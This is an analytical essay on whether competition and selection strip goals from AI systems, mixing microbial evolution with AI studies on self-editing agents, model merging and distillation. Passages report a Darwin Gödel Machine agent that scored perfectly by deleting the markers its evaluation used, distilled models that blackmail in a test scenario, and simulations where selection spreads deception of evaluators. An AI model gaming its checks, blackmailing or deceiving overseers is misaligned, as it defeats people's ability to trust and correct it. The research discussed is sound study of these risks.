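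A probe would need an artificial intelligence and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), to navigate and to build new probes from raw materials. Shulman suggested that instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to this. That allowance is generous, because a billionth of one exabyte is a gigabyte, 5,000 times the 200 kilobytes assumed above. The engines, shielding and factory equipment would weigh far more than the data, so the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the other civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences, such as the distances between stars or collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

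Shulman offers these numbers as illustrative guesses. Timing matters more to his argument. The civilisation that values happy lives does not have to create any during the race. It can expand at nearly full speed until it reaches the last accessible galaxies, and only then use its resources for what it wants, so its goal diverts almost no resources from competing.

A bacterium can do something slightly similar by switching a gene off until conditions change, so that it doesn't have to make the protein in the meantime. But mutations eventually ruin an unused gene, while Shulman expects error-correcting codes to protect a dormant goal from this kind of damage.

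Waiting also works only if the competition ends. In Shulman's scenario it does, because the expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. He accepts that in an endless race, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be decisive. Competition between companies for customers has no such endpoint, so an agent that put off its goals until the market settled down might never act on them.

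### The cost of acting on a goal

The probes can postpone acting on their goal because it concerns what to do with resources once they have them. Other goals restrict how an agent may get resources, and an agent can't postpone those without giving them up. This is the strongest objection to the view that having a goal puts an agent at almost no disadvantage. Joe Carlsmith developed it in a 2025 talk on whether good values can compete.

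Carlsmith starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use and differ only in what they do with the resources they gain. Shulman's slow-to-spend civilisation does this. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. An agent that refuses to lie or steal can't copy a strategy of lying and stealing. An agent that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weak point that its rivals lack. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which only some agents would count as a loss. And a rival that cares little whether its successors share its values doesn't need the resources that others use to make sure they do.

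Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival like the Locusts, which value only expansion. Suppose that burning up a galaxy makes the journey to the next one 1% faster. Agents that want galaxies for some further purpose, such as making paperclips, would rather not burn them, so two such agents could agree to hold back. A rival like the Locusts has no reason to agree, because it loses nothing it values by burning galaxies. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least against values of this sort, although he also finds the power needed to enforce such limits frightening.

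He also concedes that the case is somewhat rigged, since he can pick whichever rival would do best. A real rival might have scruples or weak points. And if whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, a slightly faster rival gains much less.

Acting costs can nevertheless be enormous by comparison with storage. If an agent turns down one profitable job in twenty on principle, and its success is proportional to its profits, s is about 0.05. That is around 100,000 times the capacity cost of a 200-kilobyte description. Real values could be far from this in either direction, since customers may pay extra for an agent they can trust. (Training a goal into a model can also reduce the model's capabilities, which is a separate cost.)

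So premise 1 is mostly false of carrying costs, at least for goals in the weights, but a revised version about acting costs could be true. This changes the argument considerably, because surplus DNA costs a cell something whatever it encodes, and twice as much costs about twice as much, whereas the acting cost of a goal doesn't depend on its length. The two-word goal "never kill" could be ruinous to an army in a war, while a detailed plan for a garden to plant after the war costs the army nothing. Competition would therefore select most strongly against goals that restrict how an agent behaves now, such as Sotala's example of respect for human life and property, and might leave many other useless goals in place.

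### When concern for others pays

An agent can also gain an advantage by acting on a goal other than its own success. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, 2022) studies when evolution would favour agents that care about one another's success, and what happens when complicated strategies are penalised more than simple ones.

Their main example is the externality game. Two players each choose a number, a₁ and a₂, which can stand for how much effort they put in. The first player's payoff is

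u₁ = a₁(k·a₂ + m − a₁)

and the second player's is the same with the numbers swapped. Here m is a positive constant, and k describes how each player's effort affects the other. If k is positive, effort by one helps the other. If k is negative, it does harm.

Evolution acts on the payoffs, but the players may want something else. Suppose each tries to maximise its own payoff plus α times the other's. A player with α = 0 is purely selfish, one with a positive α is altruistic, and one with a negative α is spiteful. Earlier work by other researchers had shown that if both players know each other's α and respond rationally, exactly one value is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread in a population that has it:

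α = k/(2 − k)

When k is 0.5, this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, so each player values a gain to the other a third as much as a gain to itself. The payoffs below, for k = 0.5 and m = 1, show why selfishness loses.

| Players | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| First has α = 1/3, second is selfish | 0.446 | 0.465 |
| Both have α = 1/3 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

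An altruist among selfish players earns 0.446, while the selfish players earn 0.444 against each other, so altruism can spread when it is rare. Once altruism is common, a selfish newcomer earns 0.465 while the altruists earn 0.469, so selfishness cannot spread. The altruist puts in more effort than a selfish player would. The other player knows this and raises its own effort, because that effort now brings in more. The altruist gains more from this response than it loses through its extra effort. Concern for others works here as a credible commitment because the other player knows about it.

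DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that this result leaves out agents that always play the same number, whatever anyone else wants. Once they allow such agents, altruism is no longer the only strategy that can persist. They then deduct a small amount from the payoff of every agent that works out its best response to each opponent, because doing so takes more thought than always playing the same number. However small the deduction, the only stable strategy is then to always play the number that two selfish players would have chosen, which is 2/3 in the example above, and everyone ends up with about 0.444. This is very close to what the argument from streamlining predicts, which is that a slight penalty for complexity removes the concern for others and leaves the whole population worse off.

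The result can reverse when agents play many different games. An agent that relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game to do well in all of them, and it incurs a penalty in the model for every distinct action. An agent with a general concern for others needs only one value of α, which it applies in every game. It incurs one penalty for that value and another for the ability to reason about opponents. If the penalty per rule is high enough, the general concern has a lower total penalty and can take over.

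The researchers tested this in simulations with populations of ten agents and two versions of the externality game. Most populations settled on selfish fixed actions when there was no penalty per rule, and on a general preference when the penalty was large enough. The preference that evolved was not always benevolent. If k is negative, the stable α is also negative (−0.2 at k = −0.5), and agents gain by being known to be spiteful. When nine in ten games were harmful ones with k = −0.5, total payoffs fell nearly to the lowest possible level. When neither game had much effect on the other player, agents became selfish or settled on a single fixed action.

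DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that AI agents trained together using rewards (reinforcement learning) might develop such preferences, because training often favours simple solutions. To do so, the agents would need to know what the others want, and agents often have a reason to mislead each other about this.

Another difficulty is that the simulations set the penalty for each rule at 100 to 200 times the penalty for being able to reason at all. The researchers admit that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent incurs the penalty for reasoning once, whereas it has to learn each rule and recognise when to use it. Storing another rule in a neural network probably takes very few resources, for the same reason that storing a goal does. A high penalty per rule would have to come from learning the rule and recognising when to use it.

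## Random mutation and deliberate design

Premise 2 is that variants without the unhelpful goal keep arising. Selection can only act on variants that exist, so if nothing ever removes a goal, it will persist however much it handicaps the agents that have it. Bacteria meet this condition because copying errors keep deleting DNA, whether or not the deletions help the cell. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published the classic evidence that mutations are random in this sense in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of *E. coli*, exposed each one to a virus and counted the survivors. If the virus had caused cells to become resistant, every culture should have had a similar number of resistant cells. Instead, most had few or none, and a handful had very many because a resistant mutant had arisen early, before the virus was added, and had multiplied.

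Developers train AI models towards a target, fine-tune them to correct particular faults, or run automated searches for better versions. Unlike random mutations, these changes can be directed, and they can add or remove a goal much faster than natural selection does.

### Selection and transmission

An equation devised by the geneticist George Price keeps the two influences apart. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for one generation at a time:

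z̄(t+1) − z̄(t) = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xₛ(z′ − z)

Here z is any measurable trait, and a bar marks an average over the population. Each type of organism or model has a fitness f, which measures how many successors it leaves, and makes up a share xₛ of the population after selection. Its successors have an average trait value of z′, which may differ from its own z. The covariance is the selection term, which is negative if types with a high z tend to leave fewer successors. The sum is the transmission term, which measures how far successors differ on average from their parents.

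Suppose half of a population of models has some goal, and the other half is 1% fitter. Let z be 1 for models with the goal and 0 for the rest, so that z̄ is the goal's share of the population, which starts at 0.5. The fitnesses are 1 and 1.01, so the average is 1.005. If successors always match their parents, the transmission term is zero, and selection lowers the goal's share to 0.5/1.005, or about 0.4975, a drop of about 0.0025.

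Suppose designers put the goal back into 1% of the lean half's successors. Those successors make up 0.5025 of the new generation, so the designers raise the goal's share by about 0.005, twice what selection took away. Designers who remove the goal from 1% of its carriers' successors lower its share by about the same amount.

| What designers do | Selection term | Transmission term | Goal's new share |
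|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.0025 | 0 | 0.4975 |
| Put the goal into 1% of lean successors | −0.0025 | +0.0050 | 0.5025 |
| Remove the goal from 1% of carriers' successors | −0.0025 | −0.0050 | 0.4925 |

By the same arithmetic, if designers restore the goal to a fraction u of lean successors in every generation, and lean models have an advantage of s, the goal's share of the population settles at about u/s, where restoration offsets the lean models' advantage. With an s of 1%, restoring the goal to one lean successor in a thousand keeps it in about 10% of the population. If u is larger than s, the goal eventually spreads to every model.

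Restoring a lost goal often enough to preserve it takes very little effort if the goal's only disadvantage is the storage it uses. In the previous section, that disadvantage was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a 200-kilobyte goal, so designers could offset it by restoring the goal to one lean successor in two million. It would be harder to preserve the scruples of an agent that turns down one job in twenty on principle. Designers would have to restore them to about 5% of lean successors in every generation, and they would have to want to do so even though the scruples make the agent less profitable.

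Microbes also have a transmission term, but nobody controls it. It includes deletion bias, which shortens genomes whatever selection favours. In AI, the term can be large and either positive or negative. If designers remove a goal from 1% of its carriers' successors each generation, its share halves in about 70 generations even if the goal puts an agent at no disadvantage. The goal would disappear, as the argument from streamlining predicts, but premise 4 would be false, because models without the goal would not be leaving more copies than models with it.

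### A program that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents produce the variants themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests the result.

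Its agents write software. Each consists of a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and the code around it, which includes instructions for how to work and tools for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. It then usually picks a random task that the parent failed. A separate model reads the record of the failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent, normally the parent, writes the improvement into the parent's code. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks, and then at least 50 more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

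Zhang and colleagues used two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other things, the agents had acquired a tool for replacing specific text instead of a whole file, and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The system could change only code and instructions, so any goals in the weights did not change.

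Each edit starts from a known failure, unlike a random mutation. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) adapted Luria and Delbrück's reasoning to test whether edits preferentially repair the failures that prompt them. Because the system draws the failed task at random, an edit unrelated to that task should repair it no more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. In the public logs, 12 of 145 edits repaired the task that prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance alone. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

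The edits did little to raise the overall score either. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. In a version of the system where every working child replaced its parent, whatever its score, the best agent in 80 rounds reached only 23.3%. Rong He simulated the main run using the system's real rules for choosing parents and edits that had no effect on average, some helping and some harming. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, close to the observed 50%. In terms of Price's equation, selection could explain the rise even if the transmission term were about zero, although other explanations remain possible.

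However, the edits were not random in the way that deletions are. Three different failures led to the same proposal, to let agents change a range of lines instead of rewriting a file. The instructions probably explain much of this. They call for a general improvement, and the agent that implements the proposal never sees the failure. The edits seem to reflect a language model's idea of good engineering more than the evidence it was given.

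An editor that sees a failure directly can target its changes better. In experiments by the same researcher, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own written instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. The revision repaired that question 52% of the time and the model's other failures 27% of the time. In a follow-up, seeing the failure itself rather than a similar one raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for Qwen and 7 points for a second small model, Phi-4-mini, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

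These experiments also show how an edit can remove something by accident. The original instructions told Qwen to keep its reasoning short and to finish with the answer in a set form. The editor kept that line in only 9 of 27 revisions, although its prompt asked it to preserve the rules about the answer's form. Accuracy fell by 19 points on average, and about half of that drop came from the scoring being strict about length and format.

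One set of instructions contained a false rule about navigation questions. The model ignored the rule, so it is a fair stand-in for a goal that has no effect on performance. Editors that had seen a specific failure removed the rule in 1 of 28 revisions. Editors that had seen no failure, or only the name of a weak category, removed it in 7 of 10 while rewriting the text. The samples are small, but they suggest that targeted edits leave irrelevant content in place and general rewriting removes it. If so, developers who often have models rewrite their own prompts will produce the variants that premise 2 requires without anyone intending to remove a goal.

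In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and proposing changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor in which agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, so the direction of variation could shift from one generation to the next.

### Evolution on a tree of programs

Harris's theory describes what happens in the long run if AI systems design their own successors. It starts from a standard biological model with a finite number of genotypes, in which mutation can undo earlier changes. The population in this model settles into a steady mix of genotypes, and the fittest does not always dominate. If almost every mutation ruins a very fit genotype, that genotype can lose to a less fit one whose mutants are nearly as fit as their parent.

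For AI, Harris replaces the finite set of genotypes with an infinite tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and branches lead from it to the successors it might design, each with some probability. A lineage never returns to an earlier program because there are so many possible programs. The number that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, which determines the program's fitness, but they do not decide what the program designs. This describes the Darwin Gödel Machine fairly well, but ordinary AI development less well, since developers also choose the training data and the targets.

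Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly worse, there is nothing to select among and fitness can sink towards zero. A less fit program can also have fitter descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, the lineage that led to the best agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation in the very long run. The average is geometric, so a lineage that doubles in one generation and halves in the next has a factor of 1. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and two equally likely successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. The step up or down then halves each generation, to a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The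 first program's exponent is 2, because the fitness of its best line of descendants approaches 2 without reaching it. The successor with a fitness of 0.5 can never have a descendant with a fitness above 1, so its exponent is 1 and its descendants' share of the population shrinks toward zero.

Some evidence suggests that the same distinction matters in practice. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) studied how self-improving coding systems choose which agents to modify. The usual measures, based on an agent's own benchmark results, correlated only weakly with how well its descendants eventually performed (0.27 to 0.44). A measure that pooled the results of all the agent's descendants so far correlated more strongly (0.63 to 0.78). A goal that slightly lowered a model's own performance could therefore still spread if it made the model better at designing successors.

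To guarantee that fitness rises, Harris adds a condition called η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η (eta), greater than zero, of producing a locked copy of itself, which then only makes further copies. Once a program exceeds any chosen fitness level just below the highest the population can reach, its locked copies keep multiplying at a rate above that level forever. Programs below the level multiply more slowly, and unlocked programs above it lose at least a fraction η of their offspring to locked copies in each generation. The locked copies therefore take over, and average fitness converges on the highest reachable value. The proof requires fitness to have an upper limit, because without one, unfit programs can keep reappearing in large numbers.

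Developers can copy software exactly and keep old versions, so something like locking is realistic. The theorem then comes close to the argument from streamlining. If a goal always lowers fitness by some amount, and lineages can reach equally capable programs without it, the population ends up almost entirely without the goal. But if no program ever designs a successor that lacks the goal, the fittest reachable program still has it. The argument therefore needs premise 2 even in a population that evolves forever. The theorem also gives no estimate of how many generations convergence takes.

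Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving human evaluators, and that successors inherit the two independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 2, only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest possible total of 12. A population that converges on the highest fitness therefore becomes as deceptive as it can. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still game the tests, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people.

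This result depends mostly on the addition. If deceiving evaluators took effort away from real tasks, or if people shut down lineages they caught deceiving them, the fittest program might not be a deceptive one. Where the assumptions hold, they also apply to unhelpful goals. If the fitness penalty of a goal replaces the benefit of deception, the population converges on the smallest penalty it can reach. This again requires premise 3, that successors inherit goals and capabilities independently. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, the merging of code from different lineages, and people's reactions to what the systems do.

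Eicher (2026) simulated a finite population in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* and found more varied outcomes. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment test score and a true value to the world, but only the test score affects how many copies the model leaves. Deceptive beliefs are those that score well but do harm. When test scores were unrelated to true value, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs to 35%, from a starting share that should have been about 25%. When test scores matched true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained.

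Another version of the simulation drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. At the start, 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and by the end 32% were deceptive. Part of that increase may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because some beliefs in the neutral cluster probably also score well and do harm. Deception fell significantly only when the tests adapted, the evaluators got better at judging true value, and mutation kept supplying new beliefs. So a steady supply of variants can help restore good traits as well as remove them.

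### Faster search, wrong target

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is about how fast populations adapt. In its model, each individual chooses between two actions, A and B, and only one of them produces offspring in any given generation. Suppose A succeeds in 60% of generations. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of individuals choose A. A lineage in which everyone chooses the same action dies out the first time that action fails. Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by how much more slowly it grows than the fastest-growing lineage.

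They then suppose that the environment changes so that the best proportion rises from 40% to 60%, and that only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. The table shows the average number of generations the population takes to cut its lost growth to 1% of the initial amount.

| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the better-adapted lineage grows faster | 145 |
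| Lamarckian | The badly adapted lineage also learns, closes 10% of the gap and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, an agent also tries a change that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | An evaluator keeps the best of ten such changes | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. It gains on the other lineage by about 8% per generation, so it takes more than 100 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to a large share of the population. Meanwhile, learning and search improve the rest of the population. With these numbers, learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. Lo and Zhao set this share at 10%.

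So far the evaluator has favored variants closer to 60%, which the environment rewards. Suppose it instead favors variants closer to 50%, while the environment still rewards 60%. The agents then approach 50% as quickly as they would have approached 60%, and they get there sooner if they try more variants. Once there, they still lose about a quarter as much growth as they did before adapting, even though their evaluations look excellent.

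Selection can still correct the population, because real outcomes determine who has offspring and a few individuals already behave correctly. But those individuals now gain only about 2% per generation. By the model's formulas, they need roughly 450 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator's target is 59%, they need more than 40,000 generations. A target that is nearly right does less harm, but selection takes much longer to correct it.

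Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues had also used the system to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model acts as if it had used a tool when it had not. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect it.

In the model, a goal that doesn't help an agent compete is a wrong target. If developers keep training agents towards it, the agents will acquire it quickly, and competition will remove it only at a rate set by the disadvantage it causes. If the disadvantage is small, that could take longer than any AI lineage lasts. But if the developers' own evaluations penalise the goal, search will work against it. A goal that makes an agent slower or less willing to complete benchmark tasks could then disappear in a handful of generations, far sooner than it would through selection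 among random variants.

### Compression as deliberate streamlining

Developers also shrink models on purpose, much as biologists have engineered a minimal cell by removing genes from a bacterium. Pruning removes weights, or whole blocks of them, that contribute little to the model's output. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. For a model with a trillion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the file from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In each case the developer wants a model that is cheaper to run and almost as capable.

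Compression can damage a goal even if nobody intends to remove it. Quantisation rounds every weight, regardless of what the weight does. By the estimates in the previous section, a network with 4-bit weights may hold less than half as much information per weight as an uncompressed one, so a network that was nearly full must lose some of what it stored. In this respect, compression is more like random mutation than most other changes developers make to models.

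Pruning is more selective. Developers often run the model on a sample of text and remove the parts that matter least there. A goal that influences ordinary behaviour is therefore likely to survive, while one that matters only in rare situations, such as an aversion to some unusual kind of harm, is more likely to be lost. Distillation has a similar weakness, because the smaller model may not learn a goal that the larger model's answers seldom reflect. Developers then test the compressed model and may train it further to recover lost performance. If they test only its capabilities, they can miss the loss of a goal.

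Compressed models spread partly because they are small, as premise 4 requires. But losing a particular goal doesn't make a compressed model any smaller (see the previous section), so a developer who notices the loss can restore the goal by fine-tuning without making the model larger.

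## Copying weights and the inheritance of goals

Premise 3 is that a variant can lose goal content while keeping its capabilities, and that its copies inherit the loss. The part about inheritance seems right, because computers copy files far more reliably than cells copy DNA. But copying preserves a goal just as reliably as it preserves the loss of one. Copying a model also copies its goals along with its capabilities, so a goal that is of no use to the model can still spread if the model is good enough.

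### Exact copies

A model's weights are stored in a file. To check a copy, a computer can run the original and the copy through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a checksum. If the checksums differ, the computer copies the file again. With the widely used SHA-256, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of producing the same checksum as the original.

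Memory chips and disks also use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let the hardware repair damage. The simplest code stores every bit three times and uses the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the probability that at least two of the three flip and make the majority wrong is about 3 × 10⁻¹². Practical codes achieve similar protection with much less extra storage.

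At the mutation rate that Chen and colleagues measured in *Prochlorococcus*, a genome of 1.3 million base pairs would acquire a new mutation about once in 2,200 copies. A trillion weights of 16 bits each make 16 trillion bits, so the same error rate per bit would put about 5,600 errors into every copy of the model. With checksums, there are normally none. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has argued that replicators with this sort of protection would not evolve at all.)

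A goal in the weights stays the same even after a thousand successive copies. It changes only if someone changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning or compressing the model.

### Muller's ratchet

Asexual organisms have no such guarantee. In 1964, the geneticist Hermann Muller described how harmful mutations can build up in them even though selection acts against each one. Suppose that every genome acquires on average U harmful mutations per generation, and that each lowers fitness by s. In a population of N individuals, selection and mutation come into balance when the number with no harmful mutations at all is about

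n₀ = N × e^(−U/s)

With a million individuals, a U of 0.1 and an s of 0.01, n₀ is only about 45. Sooner or later, by chance, none of these individuals leaves descendants. The best remaining individuals then have one harmful mutation each, and the same thing happens to them. A mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one is very rare, so the process hardly ever goes backwards, which is why it is called Muller's ratchet.

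Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different lineages, can stop the ratchet, because two genomes with different defects can produce one with neither. *Horizontal transmission and recombination maintain forever young bacterial symbiont genomes* compared bacteria that live inside marine bivalves. Those that passed almost entirely from parent to offspring recombined extremely rarely, and their genomes had moderately decayed.

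Copying weights introduces practically no harmful mutations (U is close to zero), so damage doesn't accumulate as it does in Muller's ratchet. A long series of fine-tunings is more like the ratchet, because each one may damage something that nobody tests for. But developers can usually go back to an earlier file, while bacteria can't recover a lost ancestral genome.

### Hitchhiking

When a computer copies a model, it copies all the weights together. Geneticists call traits linked if organisms tend to inherit them together, and they say a trait hitchhikes if it spreads because it is linked to a favoured one.

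Suppose a new model's capabilities give it a 5% advantage over its rivals, but it also has a goal that none of them have, which puts it at a disadvantage of one part in a million. Its net advantage is 4.9999%, so by the 14/s rule the model, along with its goal, goes from one in a million to half the population in about 280 generations, just as it would without the goal. Even a goal that puts a model at a substantial disadvantage when the model acts on it can spread this way.

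| Disadvantage from the goal | Model's net advantage | Generations to reach half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 280 |
| One part in a million | 4.9999% | 280 |
| 1% | 4% | 350 |
| 4% | 1% | 1,400 |

By this calculation, a goal can spread even if it harms people. If the available model that programs best also tends to deceive its users, and the developers who choose it don't notice, that tendency spreads too.

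Once the model has taken over, every member of the population has the goal, so selection can remove it only if a leaner variant of the model appears without that goal. That variant has an advantage of one part in a million over its relatives, so it needs about 14 million generations to reach half the population.

It is unlikely to get them. Suppose another 5% improvement arises in a single model while the lean variant is still rare. That model almost certainly has the goal. During the 280 generations the improvement takes to spread, the lean variant gains only about 0.03% on its unimproved relatives, and the improved model displaces both. In a population with frequent large improvements and no recombination, whether a very slightly disadvantageous goal survives depends mostly on which lineage happens to improve next.

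With recombination, however, the capability can spread without the goal. Suppose that in each generation, one in a thousand models with the new 5% capability exchanges its goal content with a randomly chosen member of the population. By the time the capability has spread, roughly 1 − e^(−0.28), or 24%, of the models have it without the goal. If one in a hundred makes such an exchange, the figure is about 94%.

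### Recombination in the ocean

Microbiologists measure how much *Pelagibacter* and other SAR11 bacteria exchange DNA using r/m, the ratio of DNA sequence changes caused by recombination to those caused by mutation. In most bacteria, it ranges from below 1 to a little over 10. *Single-cell genomics reveal low recombination frequencies in freshwater bacteria* (Zaremba-Niedzwiedzka, Viklund and colleagues, 2013) reports a ratio of 61 for nine marine SAR11 genomes, close to an earlier estimate of 63, and 0.14 for the group's freshwater relatives.

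Other methods give less extreme figures. *The Evolutionary Success of the Marine Bacterium SAR11* puts recombination at about 20 times the mutation rate in surface waters, and at half that in the freshwater group. In *Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage*, Zhao, Pachiadaki and colleagues (2025) examined 105 single-cell genomes from an oxygen-poor part of the Pacific and concluded that recombination had at least twice the effect of mutation. The ratio is therefore uncertain, but all three studies found that recombination outweighs mutation in marine SAR11.

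Zhao and colleagues also found useful genes that had spread without the rest of their genome. Some SAR11 bacteria have genes that let them use nitrate in place of oxygen. In one group, these genes were 99% to 100% identical even between cells whose whole genomes were only 93% to 94% identical. The genes must have moved from one genome to another, because if one cell's descendants had replaced all the others, their whole genomes would have been nearly identical.

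The small genome may have made this easier. The bacteria lack two genes, *mutS* and *mutL*, whose proteins normally repair mismatched DNA and prevent recombination between sequences that differ too much. Selection in SAR11 can therefore act on genes more or less one at a time, and a surplus gene is less likely to survive just because it sits near useful ones. AI models would need something similar for selection to separate their goals from their capabilities as easily.

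### Merging models

People sometimes assume that AI lineages have nothing like recombination, but developers can combine models directly. In the simplest form of model merging, each weight of the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in its parents. If both parents started from a base model with weights W₀, and fine-tuning changed these by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the merged model has the weights

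W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one large image classifier. The resulting model scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and took no more computation to run than a single version.

Akiba and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the proportions for merging three models, one trained for Japanese and two for mathematics. The algorithm tried many mixtures and kept those that scored best. On mathematics problems written in Japanese, the three original models solved about 10%, 18% and 30%, while a merged model of the same size solved 52%. Merging combined capabilities from separate lineages in one model, which is the main thing recombination does for organisms.

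Merging is an imprecise way to remove a goal, though. A bacterium that takes up a piece of DNA gets some genes and not others, while averaging two models gives the new one half of every change to the weights that each parent learned. If only one parent had the goal, we can't tell from the arithmetic whether half the change produces a weaker goal, the whole goal or none. An evolutionary search for the best mixture will tend to exclude a goal that lowers the score, but a goal with no effect on the score may be kept or lost by chance.

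Averaging also works well only between related networks. Two networks trained from different random starting points can learn the same features but put them in different places, so averaging mixes unrelated weights and usually ruins both networks. Recombination in bacteria has a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments on *Bacillus subtilis* in which recombination was at least five times less efficient between sequences that were 94% to 95% identical than between nearly identical ones, and almost absent at 88% to 90%.

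An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model unchanged. It is more like a transferred gene, because other people can attach it to their own copy of the same base model and get the new skill without most of its maker's other work. Whether the adapter also contains goal content depends on what it learned from its training data.

Ideas are even easier to copy than weights. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Eric Drexler points out that when one team publishes a better network design, others can adopt it at once and combine it with their own, whereas bats can never acquire the wings that birds evolved. A developer who uses a published training method gains the capability without inheriting the goals of the model that first had it. If most of a new model's advantage comes from methods that rivals can quickly copy, its goals have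 less time to spread by hitchhiking on that advantage.

### Distillation between families

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output, can work even when the two models are unrelated and differ in design. It can also pass on traits the developer doesn't want. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* investigated three odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini model: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in an artificial test. The last two came largely from the teacher model whose answers Google had used for fine-tuning.

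*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced this kind of transfer with models that anyone can download. In each experiment, a teacher answered about 20,000 ordinary prompts, and a student from a different model family trained on the answers.

One teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed in essentially every run of a test in which an AI agent's goals conflict with its company's plans. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron, blackmailed in about 5% of runs before training and 26% afterwards. A second student, a small Qwen model, hardly ever blackmailed even after training, so the transfer is far from reliable. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play did not change Nemotron's rate. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmailed cut the rate to 8.7%.

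Another experiment used a Qwen model that denied documented facts on topics censored in China about 44% of the time. A Llama student trained on its answers denied about 35% of such facts, up from 1%, even after Conmy had removed the data on sensitive Chinese topics. Only 4 of the 20,000 prompts concerned those topics. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from an honest model lowered the rate to about 5%.

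So distillation can remove a trait as well as pass it on, if the teacher lacks the trait and the training data include situations where having it would change the model's behavior. A developer who only deletes the suspicious data may leave the trait in place.

### Subliminal learning

Traces of a model's character are more surprising in its random numbers than in its ordinary answers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning. The experimenters told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

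Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it depends on adapters. An adapter's rank limits how many independent ways it can change each part of the network. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change.

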